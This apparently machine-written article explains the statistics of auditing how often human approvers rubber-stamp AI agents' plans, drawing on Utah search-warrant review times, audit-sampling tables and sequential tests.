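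Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Developers who do this can be surprised by the result even if they understood the plan.

### Three minutes per search warrant

Utah's electronic system for search warrants provides a good record of how long people take over real approvals. A police officer who wants a warrant uses the system to submit an affidavit, a sworn statement of the reasons for the search, and a judge decides whether the reasons are sufficient. The system records when the judge opens the application and when they decide. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 applications that nearly 120 judges reviewed between March 2017 and January 2020.

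Judges approved over 93% of applications on first submission. Their median review took three minutes and three seconds, and 11% of reviews took a minute or less. The median was almost seven minutes for denials and under three for approvals.

The median affidavit behind an approved warrant had 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. Even assuming that judges could read up to 650 words a minute, De Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that they had skimmed at least half of the approved warrants or not read them in full. The findings changed little when they left out routine drink-driving warrants, near-identical affidavits or resubmissions. The recorded times are upper limits on reading time, because they include any time the judge spent editing the warrant or doing something else with the application open.

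In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), de Figueiredo cites the weak correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spends on it as another sign of perfunctory reading. The correlation coefficient is 0.07, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a few extreme values can distort a correlation, and some approvals in the data took as long as 43 hours, presumably because a judge opened the application and went away. Typical times do rise with length. Affidavits about motor vehicle offences had a median of 659 words and took judges about two minutes, while vice affidavits had a median of 1,416 words and took nearly four.

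Reading time cannot establish whether a judge understood an affidavit, and de Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long a proper review should take. A judge who has seen hundreds of similar affidavits may know which paragraphs matter. But some reviews are too short for the judge to have plausibly read the whole affidavit. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a warrant for a no-knock raid at night, based on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Reading all of them in that time would have required about 3,500 words a minute.

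De Figueiredo and colleagues also closely read a random sample of 231 approved warrants. This resembles a deep audit, except that they did not question the judges. They expected most of the approvals to be justified, and they found only several with very thin grounds or too broad a scope. If both findings are right, hasty approval was common in Utah but clearly bad approvals were fairly rare, as one would expect if most applications were sound.

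The judges also differed greatly in speed. In one district, the slowest typically took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. An organisation's approvers may differ as much, so its overall rate may describe few of them.

### What rate to plan for

The rate depends partly on the standard approvers must meet. The Utah data would suggest a rubber-stamping rate of at least 50% if judges had to read the whole affidavit, but the rate could be far lower if they only had to know the main facts that justify the search. An organisation that requires its approvers to explain how a plan could fail should expect more of them to fall short than one that asks only what the plan will do.

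Rates of a few per cent are also possible. People seem to give plans more attention than permission prompts, and approvers who see one plan a day have less reason to tire than testers who click through 50 prompts in a session. The failure rates that Bodkin and colleagues use for planning (5%, 10% and 25%) are reasonable but assumed. They use 10% as an example when sizing their proposed pilot.

A somewhat wider range is worth considering for the running example. Nobody has measured the circumstances in the last column, so they are judgements based on the evidence above.

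| Assumed rate | Rubber stamps in 1,000 approvals | Average failures in 40 audits | Where it might apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0.8 | few plans, expert approvers with enough time |
| 5% | 50 | 2 | careful approvers, some plans outside their expertise |
| 10% | 100 | 4 | mixed teams with ordinary workloads |
| 25% | 250 | 10 | many plans, approvers busy with other work |
| 50% | 500 | 20 | long plans, little time and a demanding standard |

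The organisation should design its sample mainly for the low end of this range, because a high rate will be apparent after a few audits. If the true rate were 5%, the first ten audits would include four or more failures only about one time in a thousand, so that result would be strong evidence of a higher rate. Ten audits without a failure would be much weaker evidence of a low rate, since they are compatible at 95% confidence with any rate up to about 26%.

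## How many audits it takes to bound the rate

If ten audits find no rubber stamps, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, so an organisation that tolerates at most 5% needs more than ten audits. The calculation assumes that the organisation picks approvals at random, that the approvals are independent (one rubber stamp in the sample does not make another more likely), and that every deep audit reaches the right verdict. In practice, auditors make mistakes, and one person's approvals tend to resemble each other. Both problems usually raise the number of audits needed, so the figures below are best read as minimums.

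### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a share p of approvals are rubber stamps. A randomly chosen approval then passes its audit with probability 1 − p, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, one approval passes 95% of the time, and two both pass about 90% of the time. The probability that every approval passes is 5.1% with 58 audits and 4.8% with 59.

At 95% confidence, the organisation can rule out any rate that would have given its result a probability of 5% or less. So 59 clean audits rule out a rate of 5% or more, and 58 just fail to. For a confidence level C, the number of audits must be large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ is no greater than 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

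n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to the next whole number.

| Rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Clean audits needed | Hours, at 20 per audit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 280 |
| 10% | 29 | 580 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 2% | 149 | 2,980 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |

The same sample sizes appear in other fields where people need to show that something is rare. To check that the island of Atauro in Timor-Leste was free of African swine fever, the survey in *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* called for 29 random samples from a population of 5,000 animals, enough to rule out infection in 10% of them. Nuclear engineers use Wilks' formula to decide how many measurements they need before the largest one is probably above the 95th percentile. At 95% confidence, they need 59, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological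 contamination* (2017). The calculation is the same as for audits, with a measurement in the top 5% in place of a failed audit.

After n clean audits, the 95% upper bound is roughly three divided by n, because the logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. The rule gives 7.5% for 40 clean audits and 30% for ten, while the exact bounds are 7.2% and 26%, so it errs on the side of caution. At 90% confidence the three becomes 2.3, and at 99% it becomes 4.6.

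Under this rule, halving the bound also doubles the number of audits. The organisation in the running example can do a few dozen, and even if all of them pass, it can't show that its rate is below 5% at 95% confidence. It could accept 90% confidence instead, which takes 45 clean audits. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a method for testing AI systems trained by trial and error, gives the same number for a failure rate of 5%.

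*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems that uses the same formula, notes that "a bound is not a measurement". After 59 clean audits the bound is 5%, but the true rate could be 4% or zero, and the sample has little power to tell these apart.

### Detecting a failure and bounding the rate

Detection power is the probability that a sample of n audits contains at least one failure if the true rate is p. It equals 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so it comes from the same calculation as the bound on the rate. Before auditing, the organisation can say that 59 audits have a 95% chance of including at least one failure if the rate is 5%. If all 59 pass, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

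Bodkin and colleagues use the first reading. Their table gives the number of random audits needed for a 50%, 90% or 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

| Chance of at least one failure | If 5% would fail | If 10% would fail | If 25% would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 45 | 22 | 9 |
| 99% | 90 | 44 | 17 |

The formula reproduces all nine numbers. At a failure rate of 25%, 8 audits fall just short of 90% detection (89.99%) and 16 fall just short of 99% (98.998%), so the required numbers are 9 and 17.

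Bodkin and colleagues describe 17 audits as a modest quarterly budget that gives "good confidence" of detecting a failure rate of 25%. That is right, since an organisation can rule out a rate of 25% with 99% confidence if all 17 audits pass. However, its upper bound at 95% confidence is still 16%. If the true rate were 5%, all 17 audits would pass about 42% of the time. Seventeen audits can therefore expose a group that has largely stopped understanding its work, but they are too few to show that a group meets a tolerable rate of 5%.

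### Why one failure does not estimate the rate

Bodkin and colleagues propose closer scrutiny after a single failure. That is sensible, but one failure doesn't mean the rate is probably around 25%, even though the sample was large enough to detect a rate of 25%. If only 1% of approvals were rubber stamps, 17 audits would still include at least one failure about one time in six.

If exactly one of the 17 fails, the best single estimate of the rate is 1/17, or about 6%. With a 95% bound on each side, the compatible rates run from 0.3% to 25%. A rate of 0.3% might be acceptable almost anywhere, but 25% would mean that a quarter of all approvals were worthless. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* describes the same asymmetry in disease monitoring in the European Union. If every test is negative, officials can conclude that a disease is rarer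 than the chosen threshold, but one positive test does not show that it is more common.

When comparing two possible failure rates, a single failure is evidence for the lower one if the sample is large enough, because the higher rate would probably have produced more failures. Kaur (2026) makes this point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, about tests in which evaluators try to get harmful output from an AI model. It also applies to audits. One failure in 93 audits is more than five times as probable if the rubber-stamping rate is 2.5% as it is if the rate is 5%, so the result supports the lower rate even though an audit failed.

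### Bounds when some audits fail

Some audits may fail even when an organisation's rate is acceptable. If 2% of approvals are rubber stamps, 59 audits all pass only 30% of the time, so the organisation needs a way to calculate the bound when a few fail.

The usual margin of error is unreliable when only one or two audits fail. When none fail, the standard error is zero, so the margin of error is also zero, which would wrongly imply that the organisation has proved it has no rubber stamps. The usual replacement is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, which extends the reasoning behind the zero-failure formula. The upper bound is the rate at which the probability of getting the observed number of failures or fewer drops to 5%.

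For a sample with one failure, that means adding two probabilities. All n audits pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Exactly one fails with probability n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because the failure could be any of the n audits. At a rate of 5% and with 93 audits, these are 0.85% and 4.15%, for a total just under 5%. So an organisation that finds one failure in 93 audits can report an upper bound of 5%. To report the same bound with two failures, it needs 124 audits, and AICPA's tables list 153 for three and 181 for four. Each additional failure therefore requires around 30 more audits, or 600 hours.

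The bounds for smaller samples are less encouraging. McGraw Hill reprints a table from the AICPA guide that includes these upper bounds at 95% confidence:

| Audits | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.0% | 21.7% | 28.3% | 34.4% |
| 40 | 7.3% | 11.4% | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 7.6% |

These figures hold if the organisation fixes the sample size before it starts. If it plans 59 audits, finds a failure and then decides to do 34 more, it has given itself a second chance to pass, and the calculation has to allow for that.

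When planning, the organisation also has to guess how many failures it will see. AICPA's sample sizes for a tolerable rate of 5% rise from 59, if the auditor expects no deviations, to 93 for an expected rate of 1%, 181 for 2% and 361 for 3%. The closer the expected rate is to the tolerable rate, the larger the sample needed to tell them apart. AICPA, which was writing about checking documents, says it includes the largest sizes only for illustration and is not suggesting that such samples would be worth their cost. At 20 hours each, 361 deep audits would take 7,220 hours.

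Clopper–Pearson bounds are called exact because their confidence never falls below the stated level, whatever the true rate is. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), they are wider than the best approximate intervals, so reaching a given precision takes a larger sample. The approximate methods need fewer audits because they let the confidence fall below the stated level for some true rates. An organisation that wants to show outsiders that its rate is low is probably better off using the exact bound, since critics could otherwise object that the confidence may be lower than stated.

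### Small populations

The formulas so far are for an unlimited supply of approvals, but the organisation in the example has only 1,000 in the quarter and will not audit any of them twice. Each clean audit removes an understood approval from the list, so any rubber stamps make up a slightly larger share of what is left and the next audit is slightly more likely to find one.

The hypergeometric distribution accounts for this. If K of N approvals are rubber stamps, the probability that n audits all pass is the number of ways to choose n approvals from the N − K understood ones, divided by the number of ways to choose n from all N. With 50 rubber stamps in 1,000, the first audit passes with probability 950/1,000, the second with probability 949/999, and so on. The product of these probabilities falls below 5% at the 57th audit, so the organisation needs 57 clean audits instead of 59. If it allows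 for one failure, AICPA gives 90 instead of 93.

These savings are small because 57 audits cover less than 6% of the list. In a department with only 100 approvals, ruling out five or more rubber stamps takes 45 clean audits, which is fewer than 57 but nearly half of the department's approvals. Small groups need a larger share of their approvals audited because the bound depends more on the number of audits than on the share of the population they cover.

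Bounding the rate for each approver takes even more audits. Each person in the running example gives 50 approvals a quarter, and ruling out three or more rubber stamps among those 50 takes 31 clean audits. Doing this for all 20 approvers would take 620 audits. With 57, the organisation can bound its overall rate, but not the rate for each approver.

Some official rules allow much smaller samples for small populations. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), from the inspector general's office at the US housing department, tells auditors to examine 65 items when the attribute is important, the tolerable rate is 5% and the population is over 200, which is slightly more than the formula requires. For populations of 100 to 199 items, the suggested minimum is 20. If 20 items from a population of 100 are all clean, the other 80 could still include as many as 12 faulty ones, at 95% confidence. The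 smaller minimum may be a reasonable compromise for routine compliance checks, but it does not support the same conclusion as a clean sample of 65.

The smaller hypergeometric sample sizes apply only to statements about the approvals on the list. If management wants to know how its approvers tend to behave, including next quarter, then the 1,000 approvals are a sample of that behaviour, and the required sample size is 59 again. Zipf and Valliant's *Sample sizes for an attribute sample in an audit* documents a free software function that calculates both sizes, so the organisation can see how much they differ in its own case.

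### Estimating the rate and showing that it fell

Management can use an upper bound to judge whether the rate is low enough. Estimating the rate even roughly, or finding out whether a new training course has reduced it, takes many more audits.

To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, in either direction and with 95% confidence, the organisation needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

audits. For a rate of 10% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a version that allows for the size of the population, which reduces the number to about 122 for the 1,000 approvals in the example. The organisation would then be able to say that the rate is probably between 5% and 15%, after more than 2,400 hours of auditing.

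The formula divides by the square of the margin, so halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple the sample from 138 audits to more than 550. The formula also requires a guess at the rate the audits are meant to measure. Stevenson suggests assuming 50% if nothing is known about the rate, since this gives the largest sample. With a margin of five points, that sample would be about 384 audits.

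Stevenson warns that people often confuse absolute and relative margins. A margin of five percentage points around 10% runs from 5% to 15%, but a relative margin of 5% runs only from 9.5% to 10.5%. The relative margin would take almost 14,000 audits, more than ten times the number of approvals in the quarter. A manager who asks for an estimate "within 5%" should say which they mean.

Comparing two periods is harder because both estimates are uncertain. Suppose that the rate falls from 20% to 10% after the training course. The organisation wants an 80% chance (the power of the comparison) of finding a statistically significant fall, using a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The number of audits needed in each period is

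n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and m is their average. The first term allows for chance differences between samples when nothing has changed, and the second supplies the 80% power. For 20% and 10% the terms are 0.990 and 0.420. Squaring their sum and dividing by 0.01 gives about 199 audits in each period, or almost 8,000 hours in total.

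With 40 audits per quarter, the organisation would detect this halving of the rate only about one time in four, so it should not conclude that the training failed just because the difference was not significant. A chart of these quarterly rates would also fluctuate considerably when nothing had changed, and managers would be tempted to explain every movement.

Large changes take far fewer audits to detect. Detecting a fall from 50% to 10% takes only about 20 audits in each period, so an organisation that starts with a very high rate can check with few audits whether a drastic remedy worked. Once the rate is down to 10%, detecting a further fall to 5% would take about 435 audits in each period.

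### When most approvals are rubber stamps

If rubber-stamping is the norm, a few audits are enough to reveal it. When people approve 80% of plans without understanding them, two audits will include at least one such approval 96% of the time. At 70%, three audits will do so 97% of the time.

One failure would not show that the rate is this high, for the reasons given above, but several failures in a few audits would be strong evidence. Suppose the organisation audits three approvals and at least two fail. If the true rate were 5%, this would happen less than 1% of the time, so the organisation can be confident that its rate is above the tolerable level. If the true rate were 80%, it would happen about 90% of the time. The three audits would take 60 hours, compared with 1,180 for the 59 clean audits needed to show a rate below 5%.

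Three failures in three audits rule out only rates below about 37%, at 95% confidence. Five failures in five audits are enough to show that more than half of all approvals are rubber stamps, since at a rate of 50% this would happen only about 3% of the time. But the organisation rarely needs to know whether the rate is above half. Rates of 40% and 80% both call for a major change in how people approve plans, and the hours spent on extra audits would be better spent making that change.

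A few deep audits can reveal that people very often approve plans they do not understand, but so few audits cannot establish that this is rare. An organisation that has never audited an approval might reasonably start with three or four, chosen at random, before committing to several dozen.

### Adding a prior

The methods above use only the audit results. In a Bayesian analysis, the organisation also states what it believed about the rate before the audits, as a probability distribution called the prior. It then combines the prior with the audit results into a new distribution, called the posterior. From the posterior, it can say that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below some value, given the prior and the audits, which a confidence level does not allow it to say.

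The usual choice of prior for a rate is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). If k of n audits fail, the posterior is another beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain that the prior carries the same information as having already seen a events in a + b cases. With a = 1 and no failed audits, the 95% limit is

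1 − 0.05^(1/(n + b)),

which is the classical bound with b added to the number of clean audits. The table compares the classical bound with three priors.

| Starting point | Limit after 20 clean audits | Limit after 40 clean audits | Clean audits needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior (classical bound) | 13.9% | 7.2% | 59 |
| Beta(1, 1): every rate equally likely | 13.3% | 7.0% | 58 |
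| Beta(1, 9): average rate of 10% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 50 |
| Beta(1, 19): average rate of 5% | 7.4% | just under 5% | 40 |

The flat prior saves one audit, as in the examples in *Planning*, a chapter of an online textbook on audit sampling. The Beta(1, 19) prior saves 19 audits, nearly a third of the total. An organisation that started with a Beta(1, 59) prior, which has an average rate of 1.7%, would conclude that its rate was below 5% without auditing anyone. These savings are justified only if the prior rests on evidence rather than optimism.

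Even the Beta(1, 9) prior is less cautious than it looks, because it puts the probability of a rate above 50% at only about 1 in 500. Someone who had just read about three-minute reviews of search warrants might think that probability far too low.

Winkler and colleagues show how much the prior can matter when nothing has gone wrong. In their example, a new contrast agent for medical scans has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. With a prior based on the old agent, which caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, the same data give a limit of 0.11%, about one-sixteenth as high.

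A supposedly neutral prior does not avoid the problem, because several are in common use and their results differ most when audits find no failures. After 20 clean audits, the flat prior gives a limit of about 13%, while another standard choice, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives about 9%. Before the first audit, both also imply a 50% chance that the rate is above 50%, which few organisations would believe about themselves.

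*Priors in a Bayesian audit* (Wetzels, 2021) points out that a financial auditor can base a prior on last year's audit or on knowledge of the company's controls. An organisation that audits plan approvals for the first time has neither, and nobody has published a measured rate it could use instead. After a few quarters it could use its own earlier results, although it should give them less weight if the AI planner, the approvers or the workload has changed. It should fix the prior before the audits begin and publish the classical bound next to the Bayesian one, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the audits.

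The posterior is more useful than a bound when the organisation needs the rate for a further calculation, such as how many rubber stamps to expect. Starting from Beta(1, 9), the posterior average after 20 clean audits is 3.3%, or about 33 rubber stamps in 1,000 approvals. The 95% limit would give 98, but using such a pessimistic figure does not always lead to a cautious decision. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Estimating the test's false-positive rate with the rule of three gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while the posterior average gave 5.3%. The pessimistic estimate of the false-positive rate had therefore understated her risk.

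## Pass-or-fail rules in one, two or many steps

An upper bound describes the rate, but management usually also has to make a decision, such as whether a group of approvers can keep approving plans without a second reader. The simplest pass-or-fail rule fixes a number of audits and an acceptance number, which is the most failed audits the group can have and still pass. With 59 audits and an acceptance number of zero, the group passes only if no audit fails, which puts its 95% upper bound below 5%.

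The organisation must first decide who belongs to the group. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) publishes a *Financial Audit Manual* with the federal inspectors general. Under the June 2026 edition, auditors may treat several locations as one population if their controls belong to the same overall system. Auditors consider how uniform the controls are, whether local managers can change them and how closely the central office supervises the locations. By the same reasoning, two teams with the same AI planner, written standard and workload could share a sample, while a team that sets its own approval deadlines probably needs a separate one.

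The consequences of failing also need settling in advance. A manufacturer can scrap a bad batch or send it back, but most of a quarter's plans have already run by the time the auditors finish. Failing a group of approvers therefore mainly affects its future work. Management might add a second approver, send fewer plans or pay for training. *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for sampling in audits, requires all parties to agree beforehand what will happen to a rejected batch. A supplier can resubmit the batch only after removing or replacing the faulty items. Approvers cannot go back and understand last quarter's plans in time, so a group that fails should not get a second chance with a fresh sample from the same quarter.

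### Trusting a bad group and condemning a good one

Any rule based on a sample can pass a group whose rate is too high or fail a group whose rate is acceptable. Manufacturers call the probabilities of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. PCAOB treats the first error as more serious, because it can leave a real problem undetected, and suggests allowing a 5% to 10% risk of it. The second mainly wastes effort, because an auditor who wrongly distrusts a control will test the accounts more heavily and ordinarily find that they are sound.

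An organisation that audits plan approvals has no such second source of evidence, so a group that fails by bad luck may stay under restrictions for months, and careful approvers may conclude that care makes no difference.

The risk of wrongly penalizing a good unit grows when failures are counted across many audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose suspending a unit's authority to release systems after repeated failures, and leave the details to each laboratory. A unit that has a 2% chance of failing each audit, and undergoes 17 random audits a quarter, has about a 40% chance of two or more failures within a year. A laboratory that counted two failures a year as "repeated" would therefore often suspend units with very good comprehension.

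### Tolerable and expected rates in audit practice

GAO's auditors choose a tolerable rate, an expected rate and a confidence level, then look up the sample size. For a tolerable rate of 5%, GAO's table uses 90% confidence. The last column below shows the sample sizes needed for the same acceptance numbers at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Sample at 90% confidence (GAO) | Sample at 95% confidence |
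|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 |
| 1 | 78 | 93 |
| 2 | 105 | 124 |
| 3 | 132 | 153 |
| 4 | 158 | 181 |

GAO accepts 90% confidence because its auditors generally also learn about a control from other work, such as watching staff and testing the accounts. An organisation whose only evidence is its deep audits has more reason to use 95%.

The auditor chooses a row based on the expected deviation rate. If the auditor expects no deviations, GAO recommends the first row as the most efficient. If the auditor expects a few, a larger sample with a higher acceptance number is less likely to fail a sound control. In its first quarter, an organisation may be tempted to guess a low rate to keep the sample small. After a few quarters, it can base the expected rate on its own results.

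GAO's rule for financial controls has a middle outcome. If the auditor has provisionally rated the risk of relying on a control as low and tests 45 items, no deviations confirm the rating, one allows a rating of moderate, and two or more mean that the control is ineffective. The moderate rating is based on a second table with a tolerable rate of 10%. An organisation could copy this by letting a group with one failure in 45 continue under closer supervision. In PCAOB's example of 60 items, a sample with no deviations is acceptable, two or more deviations are too many, and the auditor decides what to do about exactly one. Leaving that case to judgement is a bad idea when the people who decide also manage the approvers.

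### The chance of passing at each true rate

An operating characteristic curve shows how a rule performs by giving the probability that a group passes at every possible true rate. For an acceptance number of zero and n audits, the curve is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an acceptance number of c, it is the sum of the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c failures:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to c,

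where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n audits fail. The table gives points on the curves of four rules, all of which pass a group with a true rate of 5% no more than 5% of the time.

| True rate | 59 audits, 0 allowed | 93 audits, 1 allowed | 124 audits, 2 allowed | 181 audits, 4 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 92% | 98% | over 99% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% | 87% | 96% |
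| 2% | 30% | 44% | 55% | 70% |
| 3% | 17% | 23% | 28% | 37% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The rules protect management equally well against a rate of 5%, but they differ widely in how often good groups pass. A group that rubber-stamps 1% of plans passes the 59-audit rule just over half the time. It passes the 124-audit rule 87% of the time, but that rule takes another 1,300 hours. Even with 181 audits, a group that rubber-stamps 2% of plans fails 30% of the time. An organisation that adopts the rule that needs the least auditing should expect to fail many good groups, and should set the consequences of failing with that in mind.

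The example plan in NIST's engineering handbook page *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* makes the opposite trade-off. It checks 52 items and allows three failures. A group with a 5% failure rate would pass about 74% of the time, and one with a 15% rate about 4% of the time. This plan would suit an organisation that can accept a 5% rate and mostly wants to catch groups that are much worse.

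To design a rule, the organisation can choose two rates and the risk of error it accepts at each, then find the smallest sample that meets both conditions. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* (STAT T&E COE, 2013), a guide for US military testers, gives a plan that separates 10% from 20% with a 10% risk of either error, using 86 items and allowing 12 failures. Separating 2% from 10% with each risk capped at 5% takes 89 audits, with four failures allowed. Under this rule, a group passes 97% of the time if its rate is 2% and just under 5% of the time if its rate is 10%.

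### Stopping once the result is certain

If no failures are allowed, the first failure decides the outcome, so the organisation can stop there instead of completing a fixed number of audits. Under the 59-audit rule, a group with a true rate of 10% would then undergo about ten audits on average, and a group with a true rate of 1% about 45. Stopping early does not change the probabilities in the table, because the remaining audits could not have altered the decision.

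GAO likewise tells auditors to conclude that a control is ineffective as soon as the deviations exceed the acceptable number, and then to decide whether to continue. One reason to continue is to estimate the deviation rate, which helps show how serious the problem is. An organisation that stops at its first failure and divides failures by audits will, on average, overestimate the rate. If the first failure comes at the fourth audit, for example, the estimate is 25%.

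Organisations are much more tempted to extend a sample that has failed than to cut one short. If an organisation extends a 59-audit plan to 93 after one failure, a group with a true failure rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing the first 59 audits with no failures and a further 2.6% chance of passing after the extension. The total risk of passing such a group is 7.5%, although each rule used alone limits it to 5%. GAO tells auditors not to evaluate an extended sample with the ordinary tables, and generally to consult a sampling specialist first.

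### Two-stage plans

A second stage is legitimate if the organisation plans for it from the start. For example, it could audit 65 approvals and pass the group if none fail. If exactly one fails, it audits 42 more and passes the group only if none of those fail. If two or more fail in the first stage, the group fails without further audits. A group with a 5% failure rate passes this plan just under 5% of the time, as with the fixed rules. A group with a 1% failure rate passes about 74% of the time after an average of 79 audits, against 76% with a fixed sample of 93. The saving is modest, but the only drawback is that the auditors' schedule is less certain.

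ISO publishes ready-made plans of this type for cases where inspection is costly. The auditor passes the population if the first sample has no faults, fails it if the sample has many, and takes a larger second sample if the number is in between. The plans therefore settle very good and very bad cases quickly. In ISO's example of a buyer who will tolerate 3% faulty screws, the first sample has 63 items and the second has 228. ISO calculates that the buyer needs the second sample about 43% of the time and inspects 162 items on average.

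The plans also have a setting called "Trust", which reflects what the auditor already knows about the population. An auditor with no experience of the population, or bad experience, must use the low setting, and only strong evidence of good performance justifies the high one. At a tolerance of 5% and 70% confidence, the first sample is 36 items at low trust and 24 at high trust. An organisation that has never audited its approvals would have to start at the low setting, even if its managers trust their staff.

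One of ISO's examples is close to plan approval. To test whether a retailer's staff check incoming goods, an auditor looks for signatures on 32 delivery notes. All 32 are signed, so the auditor accepts the control as effective. In a deep audit, the auditor would ask the people who signed what they had checked.

In another example, with a tolerance of 5%, 90% confidence and medium trust, the auditor finds four wrong valuations in a first sample of 52, then seven more in a second sample of 185. The inventory passes because the total of 11 equals the acceptance number. Yet 11 faults in 237 items is a rate of 4.6%, which is too close to 5% to show that the true rate is lower. A population at exactly 5% would pass this plan about half the time, and the chance of passing falls to 10% only at a rate of about 7%. ISO acknowledges that the stated confidence does not hold in a small interval around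 the tolerance. An organisation that must show its rate is below 5% therefore cannot take "90% confidence" in these plans to mean a 10% risk of passing a group at 5%. The second stage would also take 3,700 hours of deep audits, too many for the organisation in the running example.

### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that treats each item as a stage, with the inspector deciding after every one whether to stop. According to ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017), sequential plans have the smallest average sample of all plans with similar statistical properties. For batches of very good quality, they can need up to 85% fewer items than a fixed sample, compared with up to 37% fewer for two-stage plans.

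To separate a rate of 2% from one of 10%, the organisation divides the probability of the results so far at 10% by their probability at 2%, and updates this ratio after each audit. The ratio starts at 1. A failed audit is five times as probable at 10%, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 5. A passed audit is slightly less probable at 10% (0.90 against 0.98), so each pass multiplies it by about 0.918. With both risks at 5%, auditing continues until the ratio either reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the group fails, or falls to 1/19 and the group passes.

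Nobody has to calculate the ratio during the audits, because the limits translate into a short table.

| Failures so far | Group passes at audit number | Group fails if the latest failure came by audit number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | – |
| 1 | 55 | – |
| 2 | 75 | 5 |
| 3 | 95 | 25 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 |

A group with no failures passes after 35 audits, and each failure raises the number needed to pass by 20. A group fails if two of its first five audits are failures.

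Wald's approximation for the average number of audits uses logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. Each failure adds 1.609 to the total, each pass subtracts 0.0852, and the limits are at plus and minus 2.944. If the true rate is 2%, the total falls by an average of 0.98 × 0.0852 − 0.02 × 1.609, or 0.0513, per audit. It ends at the lower limit 95% of the time and at the upper limit 5% of the time, so its average final value is −2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0513 gives about 52 audits. For a true rate of 10%, the same calculation gives about 31. A fixed sample for the same two rates and risks requires 89 audits.

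The approximation assumes that the total stops exactly at a limit, but a failure usually pushes it well past the upper limit. Following every possible path through the table gives averages of about 54 and 38 audits, which still saves roughly 40% to 60%, or 700 to 1,000 hours.

The saving shrinks when the true rate lies between the two rates the test compares. At 5%, the test takes about 77 audits on average, and about one time in four it is still undecided after 95. It also passes a group at 5% slightly more than half the time, because it was designed to catch groups at 10%. An organisation with a tolerable rate of 5% would need a test such as 1% against 5%. By Wald's approximation, this takes about 107 audits on average for a group at 1%, compared with a fixed sample of 181, but even 107 is more than the organisation can carry out.

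ISO lists several practical drawbacks of sequential plans. Inspectors don't know in advance how many items they will examine, which makes scheduling difficult. Testing items one by one is slow when each test takes a long time and several could run at once. The number inspected can also grow without limit, so ISO builds a maximum into its plans and adjusts the risks to allow for it. The organisation must choose between a fixed and a sequential plan before it starts, because switching midway can change the risks drastically. ISO concludes that sequential plans are suitable only where inspecting each item is expensive compared with the overheads, which is true of a 20-hour audit.

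Auditors also need to question people about plan approvals while their memories are fresh, so they have to select approvals as the quarter goes on. If they draw about three a week and stop after 35 clean audits, they will finish around week 12. If they draw six a week, they will finish in week six and miss the second half of the quarter, when the group might have been busier or had a new planner. PCAOB advises auditors to use a selection method that can reach the whole period. The organisation can either spread its audits over the quarter or limit its conclusion to the weeks it sampled.

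### Why an ordinary bound fails if you keep checking it

Wald's test is used to decide between two rates chosen in advance. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only if the researcher fixes the sample size beforehand. It is therefore a mistake to watch an ordinary upper bound as the audits come in and stop when it is low enough, though many managers would rather work this way than use Wald's test.

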